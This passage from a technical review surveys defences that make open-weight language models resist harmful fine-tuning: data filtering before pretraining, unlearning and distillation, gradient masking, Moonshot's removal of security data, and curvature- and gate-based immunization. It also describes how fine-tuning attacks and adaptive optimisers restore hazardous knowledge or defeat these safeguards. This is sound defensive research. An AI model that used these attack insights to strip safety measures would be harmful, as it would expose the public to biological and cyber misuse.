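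Sondej and Yang expect full protection to require removing orders of magnitude more facts than they did. Computing power is unlikely to be the limit, since CIR needs about two seconds per fact on one GPU. But experts in biology and cybersecurity would have to write the facts down one by one, and the list would be dangerous to publish.

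## Training a model that never learns the hazardous material

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge, and someone has to specify what to remove. Developers can avoid both problems by filtering the relevant documents out of the data before training. Any loss of capability then occurs in pre-training, and its size depends mostly on how much harmless text the developers remove along with the hazardous text.

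The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full data and others on a version with material on biological threats filtered out. The training was otherwise identical, which makes this comparison cleaner than most comparisons between rival defences.

### How the filter works

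The filter begins with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To build it, O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model extract terms from 15,231 papers that WMDP's developers had labelled as hazardous. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in hazardous papers rather than general biology papers. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of the terms. This text search needs no graphics processors and immediately clears about 91% of documents.

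A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier on 198,184 labelled examples, can then review the flagged documents. The original hazardous examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the team also generated versions written as lectures, exams and articles. They split long documents into chunks and rejected a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set this very low threshold because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

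The "strong filter" skips the classifier and rejects everything that the blocklist flags. It removed 8.42% of documents (about 34.5 million) from the main pre-training stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage with more specialised text. The "weak filter" filters the main stage the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%.

Most of the removed documents were probably harmless. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The hazardous share seems to be even lower in the real training data. When the team used the classifier in the main stage with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of documents. By the classifier's scores, about eight in nine of the documents the blocklist removed were more likely to be harmless than hazardous.

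### Scores before any attack

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The multiple-choice column uses the 868-question subset of WMDP biology. In the completion test, the prompt leaves out the answer options, and the evaluators check which option the model assigns the highest probability. Chance is 25% on both tests. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

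| Filter | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, completion | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

The strong filter lowered MMLU by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter raised LAMBADA by seven points, but probably not because the model knew less about viruses. LAMBADA scores change easily, and a short round of training on multiple-choice questions raised them by 8 to 10 points with or without filtering. The average on the other three general tests was 59.0 without a filter, 59.2 with the weak filter and 58.3 with the strong one.

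These differences are about as large as the measurement uncertainty. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model starts at 45.7% on MMLU and 51.9% on LAMBADA. Compared with those scores, the model trained with the weak filter is one point lower on MMLU and only two points higher on LAMBADA. Filtering therefore seems to have lowered MMLU by zero to two points, far less than TAR did.

The strong filter removed more data than the weak filter, with little added benefit. The model trained with the strong filter scored only 0.5 points lower than the model trained with the weak filter on average across the two WMDP tests, and 1.6 points lower on MMLU.

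The team also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents without hazardous biology. Both gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points.

However, the unfiltered model did not know much about the subject. It scored 52.8% on the full biology test, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 70%. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at this level to save computing power for more filtering experiments. A stronger model might work out more of the missing material from the remaining data. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, or models that learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

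### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The 10,000-step attack made two passes over 24,453 hazardous papers, for a total of 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training LoRA adapters. The attacker had nearly ideal training data because WMDP's developers had written questions from papers in this collection.

According to a summary by O'Brien and colleagues, all the models learned some of the material, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. A rerouted version of the unfiltered model returned to its original level after a small part of the attack. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also restored the rerouted model's knowledge but did not change the filtered models' scores. Because harmless text had restored hazardous knowledge in models trained with RMU and TAR, its failure to do so in the filtered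 models is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge rather than having it suppressed.

The protection is still limited. O'Brien and colleagues count a model as tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model on hazardous knowledge after the attack, and they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run 100 can easily run a few thousand more. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

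They expect data to be the main obstacle for an attacker. Creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to assemble. But some of that money paid for test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database. The cost to a real attacker is uncertain.

To measure how much a passage in the prompt helps a model, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. This ability to use a passage may add little danger when the passage is easy to find, because a person could read it themselves. A company that hosts its own model could use the ability to give trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

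The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This slightly slowed relearning, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions, possibly because the models still learned from the false documents how the subject's concepts are related.

### The neighbouring biology

O'Brien and colleagues report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities". The word "unrelated" excludes the abilities most likely to suffer, those that depend on ordinary biology and medicine.

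They describe the effects as minor on both of their MMLU groups, one covering the 53 less related subjects and the other covering high-school and college biology. Neither group includes virology or medical genetics, because these overlap too much with WMDP. Virology was among the subjects RMU had damaged most, so this breakdown leaves out a subject where one would expect a large loss.

The overall MMLU score includes those subjects, but a 24-point drop in the four biology-related ones would be enough to explain the strong filter's entire 1.7-point loss. For the weak filter, a drop of between 1 and 14 points would be enough, depending on which of the two baseline scores one uses.

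High-school biology probably survives filtering because much of it appears in documents without specialised terms, but more advanced material may be lost. A published sample of the blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells", "immunosuppressive therapies", "bioinformatics" and the name of an HIV drug. Any two of these are enough to flag a document, so the strong filter would remove an article on how inactivated vaccines produce memory B cells. None of the general tests measures whether a model could still help a transplant nurse or a vaccine researcher.

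Using the classifier in both stages should preserve more of this material. It gave almost the same protection as the weak filter, averaging 30.5% across the two WMDP tests compared with the weak filter's 30.4%. Measuring the benefit would require tests of immunology, infectious disease and clinical medicine.

The models also had no instruction training, and the team did not test them on written answers or conversation, where most of TAR's damage appeared. Filtering is less likely to cause such damage because the model still goes through ordinary pre-training and nothing later distorts its activations.

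### What filtering cannot replace

Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general behaviour. Other researchers have filtered toxic and harmful text out of pre-training data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

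Their explanation is that detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. If this is right, a developer who filters the data still needs refusal training, and any capability lost to refusal training is in addition to what is lost to filtering.

Filtering out hazardous knowledge can also fail. Casper and colleagues report that one filter was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to its open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they spent on filtering, so it is hard to tell why results differ.

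### Compute as part of the alignment tax

Filtering adds very little compute to a training run that a developer already plans. The 0.83% overhead covers building and running the full two-stage filter, which took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with 3.14 × 10²² for training one of the models. The weak filter added 0.61%. About 70% of the full filter's overhead was preparation, mainly generating examples for the classifier, and a developer could reuse that work. Screening the documents added about 0.25% to the training compute.

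The percentage should also fall as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues estimate training compute from their own runs as

*training compute = 8.32 × parameters × tokens*

The compute needed for screening depends on the number of tokens but not on the size of the model, so the full filter would add about 0.08% to the training compute of a model ten times as large trained on the same text.

A developer who has already trained a model would have to pre-train again to use filtering. One pre-training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100 processors, whereas rerouting an existing 8-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on a single, older A100. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover only at the end of a long run that a filter was ineffective, and may then have to start over.

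Removing documents also leaves less text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the lost text by repeating some of the remaining data, which is easy when a dataset is large relative to the model. The loss might matter more to a developer who already uses nearly all the good scientific text available.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation after unlearning is a middle option between patching a finished model and pre-training a new one. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. A teacher that has been through unlearning may still have hazardous knowledge in its weights, but that knowledge rarely appears in its outputs. The student learns only from those outputs, so it should gain the teacher's general ability without the hidden knowledge.

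A student that starts from random weights has to learn everything from scratch. UNDO, the method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), saves some of this work by starting with a copy of the unlearned model and partly overwriting its weights with noise. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but it also means the student has to relearn more of its general ability.

UNDO resisted relearning better than sharpness-aware minimisation, representation noising and UNDIAL at every attack strength in the comparison. UNDIAL also uses distillation but doesn't add noise to the weights, so the noise probably contributes to the protection. UNDO still has a trade-off with capability. In the experiments, varying how much general ability the teacher had to retain produced models with different balances between ability and forgetting.

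Distillation takes considerably more compute than unlearning by fine-tuning, as the paper acknowledges. Ordinary training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, by a standard estimate, and two of those are for running the model forwards. Distillation also runs the teacher forwards, which adds two more if the teacher is the same size. At eight operations instead of six, distillation uses less compute than ordinary training from scratch only if it needs less than three-quarters as many tokens.

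If a developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, applying unlearning to the large model first adds very little training. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiments on this method used models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps, compared with 6.9 billion parameters and 10,000 steps in their own work.

### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

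Developers can also let the model learn the hazardous material but control which parameters store it. In gradient routing, they label the hazardous text and allow it to update only certain parameters, which they can delete after training. Selective gradient masking (SGTM), from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), is a recent version of this method.

Suppose a toy model's prediction is the sum of two weights that both start at 0, and predicting the hazardous text requires a sum of 1. Ordinary training changes both weights equally, so each ends at 0.5, and deleting the second leaves half the knowledge. If training instead blocks updates to the first weight on hazardous text, the first stays at 0 and the second rises to 1, so deleting the second removes all the knowledge.

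This also suggests why the method can tolerate labelling errors. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it normally. In the toy model, by contrast, the second weight has already learned to predict such text, so an unlabelled document causes almost no error and barely changes the first weight. In a synthetic experiment with two languages, *Beyond Data Filtering* found that very little information leaked from unlabelled documents into the parameters that remain.

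In that experiment, and in another that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, SGTM balanced retained and removed knowledge better than filtering did. It also withstood adversarial fine-tuning, unlike unlearning after training. But SGTM makes training less efficient, and *Beyond Data Filtering* recommends it where greater safety justifies that penalty. Part of the penalty presumably comes from training parameters that the released model won't have. Removing biology as a whole also avoids the harder problem of separating dangerous biology from useful biology.

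SGTM has to be in place during pre-training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents REX, a method meant to achieve a similar result in a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them and then deletes them.

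With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after deletion, because masking keeps new hazardous material out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they already know. REX therefore also changes which experts handle which text and makes the original ones forget the hazardous material. With these additions, deletion left 30.5 to 36.6 points on WMDP's biology test, and a final cleanup removed the rest. If that cleanup works like ordinary unlearning, the knowledge it removes may be the easiest for an attacker to restore.

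### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied data removal to a far larger model and published a before-and-after result. Its launch post describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, made by giving the earlier Kimi K3 much more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software vulnerabilities as this training increased. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning.

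Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working exploits for recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software. A version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released version. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Kimi K3's score as 33%. Removing the data therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the rest apparently came from other training.

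Unlike the models in *Deep Ignorance*, Kimi K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking, and Moonshot only avoided teaching it more. Much of hacking ability also seems to come from being good at programming. Casper and colleagues had listed cybersecurity as an open problem for filtering because offensive and defensive skills are so closely intertwined.

The released model still did well on general coding. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. But these results don't include the version trained on the security data, and the additional reinforcement learning could have outweighed a loss from the missing data. The effect of leaving out the data on general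 coding is therefore unknown.

The data removal may also make the model less useful to defenders, because finding a vulnerability to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit it. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software.

The fall from 90.5% to 81.0% shows that the model lost some of the targeted ability, but it does not measure tamper resistance. To measure that, Moonshot or an outside tester would have to fine-tune both versions on the same security data and see how long the gap lasts. An attacker may not need to close the gap, since the released model already completes 81% of the tasks.

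## Later fine-tuning: regaining lost capability and adapting the model

Attackers use fine-tuning to remove safeguards, but ordinary users also rely on it to adapt open-weight models. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own documents, or a software company on its own code. If a safeguard reduces a model's capability, the loss matters less to these users when a short fine-tuning run can reverse it. But a safeguard that slows harmful learning might also slow useful learning, even if it doesn't lower any test score.

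### The symmetry argument

Lost capability may be harder to regain, and the model harder to adapt, with deep safeguards than with shallow ones. Shallow training suppresses abilities without erasing them, which is why a few steps of fine-tuning can bring back harmful behaviour. Any useful ability it suppressed by accident should come back just as easily. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make changes that fine-tuning can't undo. If it damages something that harmful and useful abilities share, fine-tuning shouldn't be able to undo that damage either, so its alignment tax would last, unlike that of shallow training.

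Later fine-tuning could plausibly restore a lost ability, but it can also remove the safeguard. After reasoning training, Huang and colleagues' chat model was much more accurate but also gave harmful answers much more often. The same training would probably restore much of the reasoning ability that blunt refusal training had destroyed, and would probably bring back many of the harmful answers too. The developer would then lose much of the safety it had sacrificed that ability to get.

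The second half rests on the assumption that lasting changes are changes to parts of the model that many capabilities share. Sondej and Yang's unlearning experiments suggest the opposite, because fine-tuning repaired the damage to shared concepts, while changes specific to the hazardous facts tended to last. Filtered pre-training is an even clearer counterexample, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted long fine-tuning attacks yet had lost little on MMLU. Lasting loss can therefore be limited to hazardous knowledge.

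In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues study whether unlearning can be reversed, and distinguish reversible from irreversible forgetting. The distinction also applies to useful abilities that a safeguard damages by accident. A developer wants the loss of hazardous knowledge to be irreversible and any other loss to be reversible. An experiment can show only that a loss persisted through a certain amount of training on certain data, not that it is permanent.

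With a low weight on tamper resistance, TAR's second stage seemed to undo some of the damage from the first. But the refusal version of TAR still scored well below the refusal-trained model on MT-Bench after a final round of ordinary instruction training. Tamirisa and colleagues give no score from before that round, so the amount of recovery is unknown.

### Slowing harmful learning through curvature

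Model immunization is meant to make harmful fine-tuning slow without removing anything from the model. One version changes the shape of the harmful loss, the quantity an attacker trains the model to reduce. This loss can be pictured as a landscape over the model's weights, with the attacker trying to walk downhill. Progress is slow in a long valley with steep walls and a nearly flat floor, because large steps overshoot and climb the opposite wall, while small steps hardly move along the floor.

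The condition number *κ* measures how extreme the valley is:

*κ = steepest curvature ÷ shallowest curvature*

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move. Suppose a model has just two weights, *x* and *y*, and the harmful loss is

*loss = ½(a·x² + b·y²)*

with *a* larger than *b*, so that *κ = a ÷ b*. The attacker wants to reach the minimum, where both weights are zero. A gradient step of size *η* multiplies *x* by 1 − *ηa* and *y* by 1 − *ηb*. The best fixed step size is 2 ÷ (*a* + *b*), which shrinks the distance to the minimum at every step by the factor

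*(κ − 1) ÷ (κ + 1)*

With a condition number of 10, this factor is 0.818, and cutting the error 100-fold takes about 23 steps. With a condition number of 1,000, the factor is 0.998, and the same improvement takes about 2,300 steps.

Fine-tuning on a useful task slows down just as much if the task's loss has the same shape and learning it means moving along the same shallow direction. But the curvature depends on the training data as well as the weights, so a developer can in principle stretch the valley for harmful data and leave it unchanged for useful data. Whether this works in practice depends on how much the two tasks rely on the same directions.

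In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) build on a 2025 method by Zheng, Bai, Bullins and Yeh that raises the condition number of the harmful loss. They point out that the usual theorem gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, so a high condition number allows slow learning but does not guarantee it.

In the two-weight example, let *a* be 1,000 and *b* be 1, and start with both weights at 1, where the loss is 500.5. An attacker who takes a single step of size 0.001 moves *x* to zero and *y* to 0.999. The weights are still far from the minimum, but the loss has fallen by 99.9%, to 0.5. If most of the harmful loss lies in the steep directions, the attacker gets most of the benefit immediately and may not care that the rest is slow.

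Adaptive optimisers weaken the guarantee further. Adam, which is commonly used to train language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so weights with small gradients take larger steps than they otherwise would. In a simplified version of the example, where the optimiser moves each weight by 0.01 per step regardless of gradient size, both weights fall from 1 to 0.01 in 99 steps, whatever the condition number. Adam helps the attacker less in real models, because it rescales each weight separately and a shallow direction may combine many weights. Still, a bound derived for plain gradient descent provides little assurance against an attacker who uses Adam.

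### Adding a plateau

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the harmful gradients themselves have to be small. For plain gradient descent on a simplified, bowl-shaped loss, they prove a lower limit on the harmful loss that remains after *t* steps. For practical learning rates it has the form

*remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ · initial loss − gradient term*

where both losses count from the lowest achievable value. The gradient term grows with the learning rate and with the squared size of the gradients along the way. With a condition number of 1,000, the first part alone would keep 74% of the loss in place after 100 steps. Large gradients can cancel that entirely, as in the example.

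The BECON method therefore adds a plateau term and a pair of curvature terms to ordinary refusal training. The plateau term penalises any drop in harmful loss after a small step towards harmful answers. It is nearly the same as Booster's penalty, but gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. The curvature terms are meant to widen the range of the curvature. Computing the true curvature of a large model is infeasible, so BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups, reduces the smallest group gradient and increases the largest.

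The team tested the method's parts on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on school mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. After ordinary refusal training, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time. The curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%. When the useful task was classifying film reviews, either part alone did nearly as well as both together. Harmful answers fell from 36.3% to 12.5% with the curvature terms, 13.1% with the plateau term and 11.2% with the full method. Since the curvature terms act on the size of gradients, some of their benefit may come from flattening the loss rather than from changing its condition number. An adaptation of the original condition-number method gave no protection on either task.

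BECON delays the damage when an attacker has the weights and trains only on harmful data. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful after different numbers of passes over the attacker's data.

| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
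| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

All four defences end with almost the same results. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Booster, which lacks BECON's curvature terms, did slightly better from 10 passes onwards, so those terms brought no visible benefit in this test. Most of these figures come from a single run. When the team repeated the 20-pass attack on RepNoise with two other random seeds, the rates were 44% and 37% instead of 16%.

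The attackers here used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the early protection does not depend on attackers choosing a poor optimiser. However, this protection is an experimental result that the theorem does not cover.

### The effect on useful learning

Nguyen and colleagues also compared BECON with a model that had not been immunized. The first four rows of the table show accuracy on general tests, and the last three show accuracy on a useful task after the models were fine-tuned for it. All figures are percentages.

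| Test | Without BECON | With BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag | 59.0 | 55.3 |
| Film reviews, after fine-tuning | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| News topics, after fine-tuning | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| School mathematics, after fine-tuning | 18.2 | 16.0 |

Scores on the four general tests fell by 1.3 points on average, but a gain on TruthfulQA partly offset larger losses on two of the others. Testing only MMLU would again have missed most of the change. The model was not generally slower to learn the useful tasks, since it learned one better, one equally well and one slightly worse.

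BECON does better on mathematics when compared with ordinary refusal training, which is the relevant baseline for comparing deep safety with shallow safety. Nguyen and colleagues describe the model without BECON as the base model, so it apparently had no refusal training either. In a separate experiment, they gave Llama-2-7B ordinary refusal training and then fine-tuned it on mathematics with no harmful data mixed in. It reached 12.2%, compared with 16.0% for BECON. Refusal training had therefore made the model worse at learning mathematics, and BECON avoided more than half of that loss. The losses on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag may also come partly from the refusal training that BECON includes.

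These results count against the simple form of the symmetry argument. BECON slowed harmful learning a great deal for the first ten passes without slowing useful learning as much. However, the useful tasks were classifying reviews and news articles, which has little in common with answering harmful requests. A harder test would use tasks closer to the blocked material, such as teaching a model to answer questions about medication safety.

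Immunizing Llama-2-7B with BECON took 5.7 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for the team's version of TAR, but used less memory. The team's TAR model probably went through far fewer simulated attacks than the original, which may partly explain its poor results in this comparison.

### Sealing the gates

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to block harmful learning inside particular parts of the network. The Llama and Qwen models contain many units that work as gates. Each gate turns its input *u* into

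*φ(u) = u ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ)*

The gradient for the gate's weights includes the slope of this function as a factor. The slope is 0.5 when the input is 0, but its size falls to about 0.05 at −4 and 0.001 at −9. Text that gives a gate a strongly negative input therefore changes that gate's weights very little.

The method, gradient-sealed unlearning (GSU), has three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on material from the forbidden subject. The next step is to find the gates whose inputs rose most during that training, since a real attack would probably use them too. Finally, the developer returns to the original model and trains it with the penalty

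*sealing loss = average of max(0, u − τ)²*

over the chosen gates, where the threshold *τ* is a negative number such as −4. With that threshold, an input of −1 contributes 9 to the average and an input of −5 contributes nothing. Two further terms suppress answers on the forbidden subject and preserve ordinary ability.

In an early test of this approach, Li and colleagues blocked all learning through the tenth of channels that had responded most to the subject, while keeping the overall size of each weight update the same as in normal fine-tuning. The model still learned about three-quarters as much of the forbidden material as it did without the block, evidently because it could learn through other channels.

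Before the attacks, the team adjusted every defended model to keep at least 95% of its original utility. For hazardous knowledge, utility means the MMLU score, so a model like Zephyr-7B, which scores about 58.5%, could lose up to 2.9 points. The team chose this limit, so it doesn't measure how much capability GSU removes, but it does allow a fair comparison of how much protection different methods provide under the same limit.

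By that comparison, GSU gains little over ordinary unlearning. The attacker fine-tuned Zephyr-7B for 150 steps on hazardous documents that the defender had not used. The table shows the highest WMDP accuracy at any checkpoint where the model kept at least 90% of its original utility.

| Defence | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 44.1 |
| RMU | 34.2 | 32.6 |
| NPO | 36.5 | 33.2 |
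| GSU | 35.0 | 30.9 |

RMU did slightly better than GSU in biology, but in other studies fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge RMU had suppressed. So the attack in this comparison was probably too mild to show which methods are durable.

A second test used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, to see whether GSU could stop a model from learning facts it had never known. The score is extraction strength, in per cent, again measured at the attacker's best checkpoint with usable capability. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GSU reduced the score from 50.1 to 27.9. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attacker learned almost everything, scoring 98.4 with GSU and 98.5 without. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attacker scored higher against GSU (86.2) than against no defence (53.7), presumably because the undefended copy lost too much general ability before it had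 learned the rest of the facts.

Measurements inside a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model show that the seal is partial and wears off. Sealing reduced the average slope of the chosen gates on the attacker's text from 0.400 to 0.308, but after ten passes of the attack the slope had risen to 0.374. On ordinary text, sealing reduced the slope by 11%, about half as much as on the attacker's text. The gates therefore also serve useful learning, as the symmetry argument predicts, but the method affects useful learning less.

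### Recovery or new learning?

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether their TAR models could still learn a harmless subject. They fine-tuned the biology and chemistry models for two passes over economics texts and measured accuracy on MMLU's two high-school economics subjects.

| TAR model | Economics before (%) | Economics after (%) | Hazardous questions before (%) | Hazardous questions after (%) |
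|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 59.7 | 64.7 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
| Chemistry | 58.6 | 62.8 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The models clearly improved without regaining much hazardous knowledge. This rules out the most pessimistic form of the symmetry argument, that any model resisting harmful fine-tuning resists all fine-tuning.

The five-point gain for the biology model is harder to interpret. TAR had probably lowered its economics score, since it lowered general accuracy by 12.6 points. Fine-tuning may have restored lost economics knowledge or added knowledge that the original model lacked. It may also have helped the model answer multiple-choice questions properly. Assuming the economics score also fell by 12.6 points, the model regained about 40% of that loss if the whole gain was recovery, and none of it if the whole gain was new learning.

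The way to find out is to give the refusal-trained model the same fine-tuning. Its improvement shows how much economics the texts teach a model that TAR has not damaged. Recovery is then the reduction in the gap between the two models:

*recovery = gap before fine-tuning − gap after fine-tuning*

If the refusal-trained model scored 70% before the economics training and 71% after it, its lead over the TAR model would shrink from 10.3 points to 6.3, and four of the five points the TAR model gained would count as recovery. If it scored 75% after the training, its lead would still be 10.3 points, and the TAR model would have learned new material at a normal rate but regained none of its loss. Tamirisa and colleagues do not report giving a refusal-trained model the same economics training as a control.

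For GSU, Li and colleagues fine-tuned defended and undefended versions of three models on economics with the same settings, and used the same two MMLU subjects. Figures are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Undefended, before | Undefended, after | GSU, before | GSU, after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 44.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
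| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.7 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 63.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 65.2 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 64.1 | −0.8 | 0.3 |

The 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 2.7 points with GSU and 1.1 without it, so more than half of the improvement with GSU was recovery of lost capability. On both Llama models, most of the small gap between the defended and undefended versions disappeared. The Qwen model became worse at economics with or without GSU, and without the undefended control, one might have blamed the defence for the decline.

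These gaps are small, and each result comes from one run. The two subjects contain about 630 questions, so the largest gap is about 11 questions. Loss on held-out economics text is a steadier measure. On the Qwen model, GSU's loss started 0.068 above that of the undefended version and finished 0.005 above it.

The undefended models gained at most 1.1 points from their economics training, which suggests that much of TAR's five-point gain may have been recovery of lost capability. But the comparison is loose because the models and training settings differ.

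Even with a proper control, a damaged model trained on an economics text may close the gap with a healthy one by learning the same facts a second time, because it has more to learn from the text. Researchers could distinguish this from true recovery by training the model on some facts and testing it on others, as relearning tests do. For example, if training on general conversation restored TAR's ability to solve school mathematics problems, the ability must have survived in the weights. Formatting errors, which explain a small part of TAR's loss on MMLU-Pro, should be among the easiest problems to fix this way.

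Recovering capability is only helpful if the safeguard survives it. Li and colleagues tested this by attacking the Qwen model after the economics training. Extraction strength reached 5.1% with GSU and 6.5% without it, so GSU kept its advantage, though a small one in absolute terms because the model learned very little from the attack even without a defence.

### When the user's data is contaminated

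Data used for harmless fine-tuning is rarely free of restricted material. Tamirisa and colleagues' warning about such material in a user's data follows from the fact that attacks on TAR often fail by breaking the model. That is acceptable when the user is an attacker, but the model could also break for a hospital that fine-tunes it on records mentioning a dangerous pathogen.

The warning does not include a threshold. The share of stray documents needed to cause trouble may be much larger than one in 10,000.

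BECON seems less fragile in this respect. Llama-2-7B solved 16.0% of the test problems after Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned it on clean mathematics data, and 15.6% when a quarter of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. The harmful examples were requests of many kinds, not technical biology, so the result isn't directly comparable with TAR's, but it does show that a model can learn a useful task from contaminated data while resisting the contamination.

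### Defences that degrade the model on purpose

A self-degrading defence deliberately makes harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability. The released model should work normally for everyone except people who tamper with it. In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) do this by training the model to answer harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. A request for help with bullying a child, for instance, might produce a short biography of J. K. Rowling. The training set has about 8,000 such pairs, and a similarity check removes pairs in which the answer happens to match the request.

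An attacker who then trains the model to give harmful answers also trains it not to give these irrelevant answers. Because the irrelevant answers are fluent and accurate, Chen and colleagues expect this training to make the model less likely to produce fluent and accurate text in general. Their theorem, which applies to a heavily simplified model, shows only that this decline can happen under certain conditions.

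The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fit the intention. OpenBookQA is a test of elementary science, and all figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4 | 33.4 |
| SDD | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| SDD after harmless fine-tuning | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| SDD after harmful fine-tuning | 29.3 | 13.8 |

On these tests, SDD removed no capability before fine-tuning, and harmless fine-tuning improved the model. After training on 100 harmful examples, none of the SDD model's answers received the highest harm rating, compared with 80% of the original model's answers.

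The comparison lacks the same control as TAR's economics test. Chen and colleagues did not report the original model's scores on MMLU and OpenBookQA after either harmless or harmful fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning might have improved the original model by more than two points, in which case SDD interfered with useful learning. Harmful fine-tuning might also have damaged the original model, in which case SDD caused only part of the collapse.

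When a model trained with SDD mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, it may give an irrelevant answer where an ordinary model would clearly refuse, which could confuse the user more. A variant of SDD starts these answers with an explicit refusal and protects about as well as the original.

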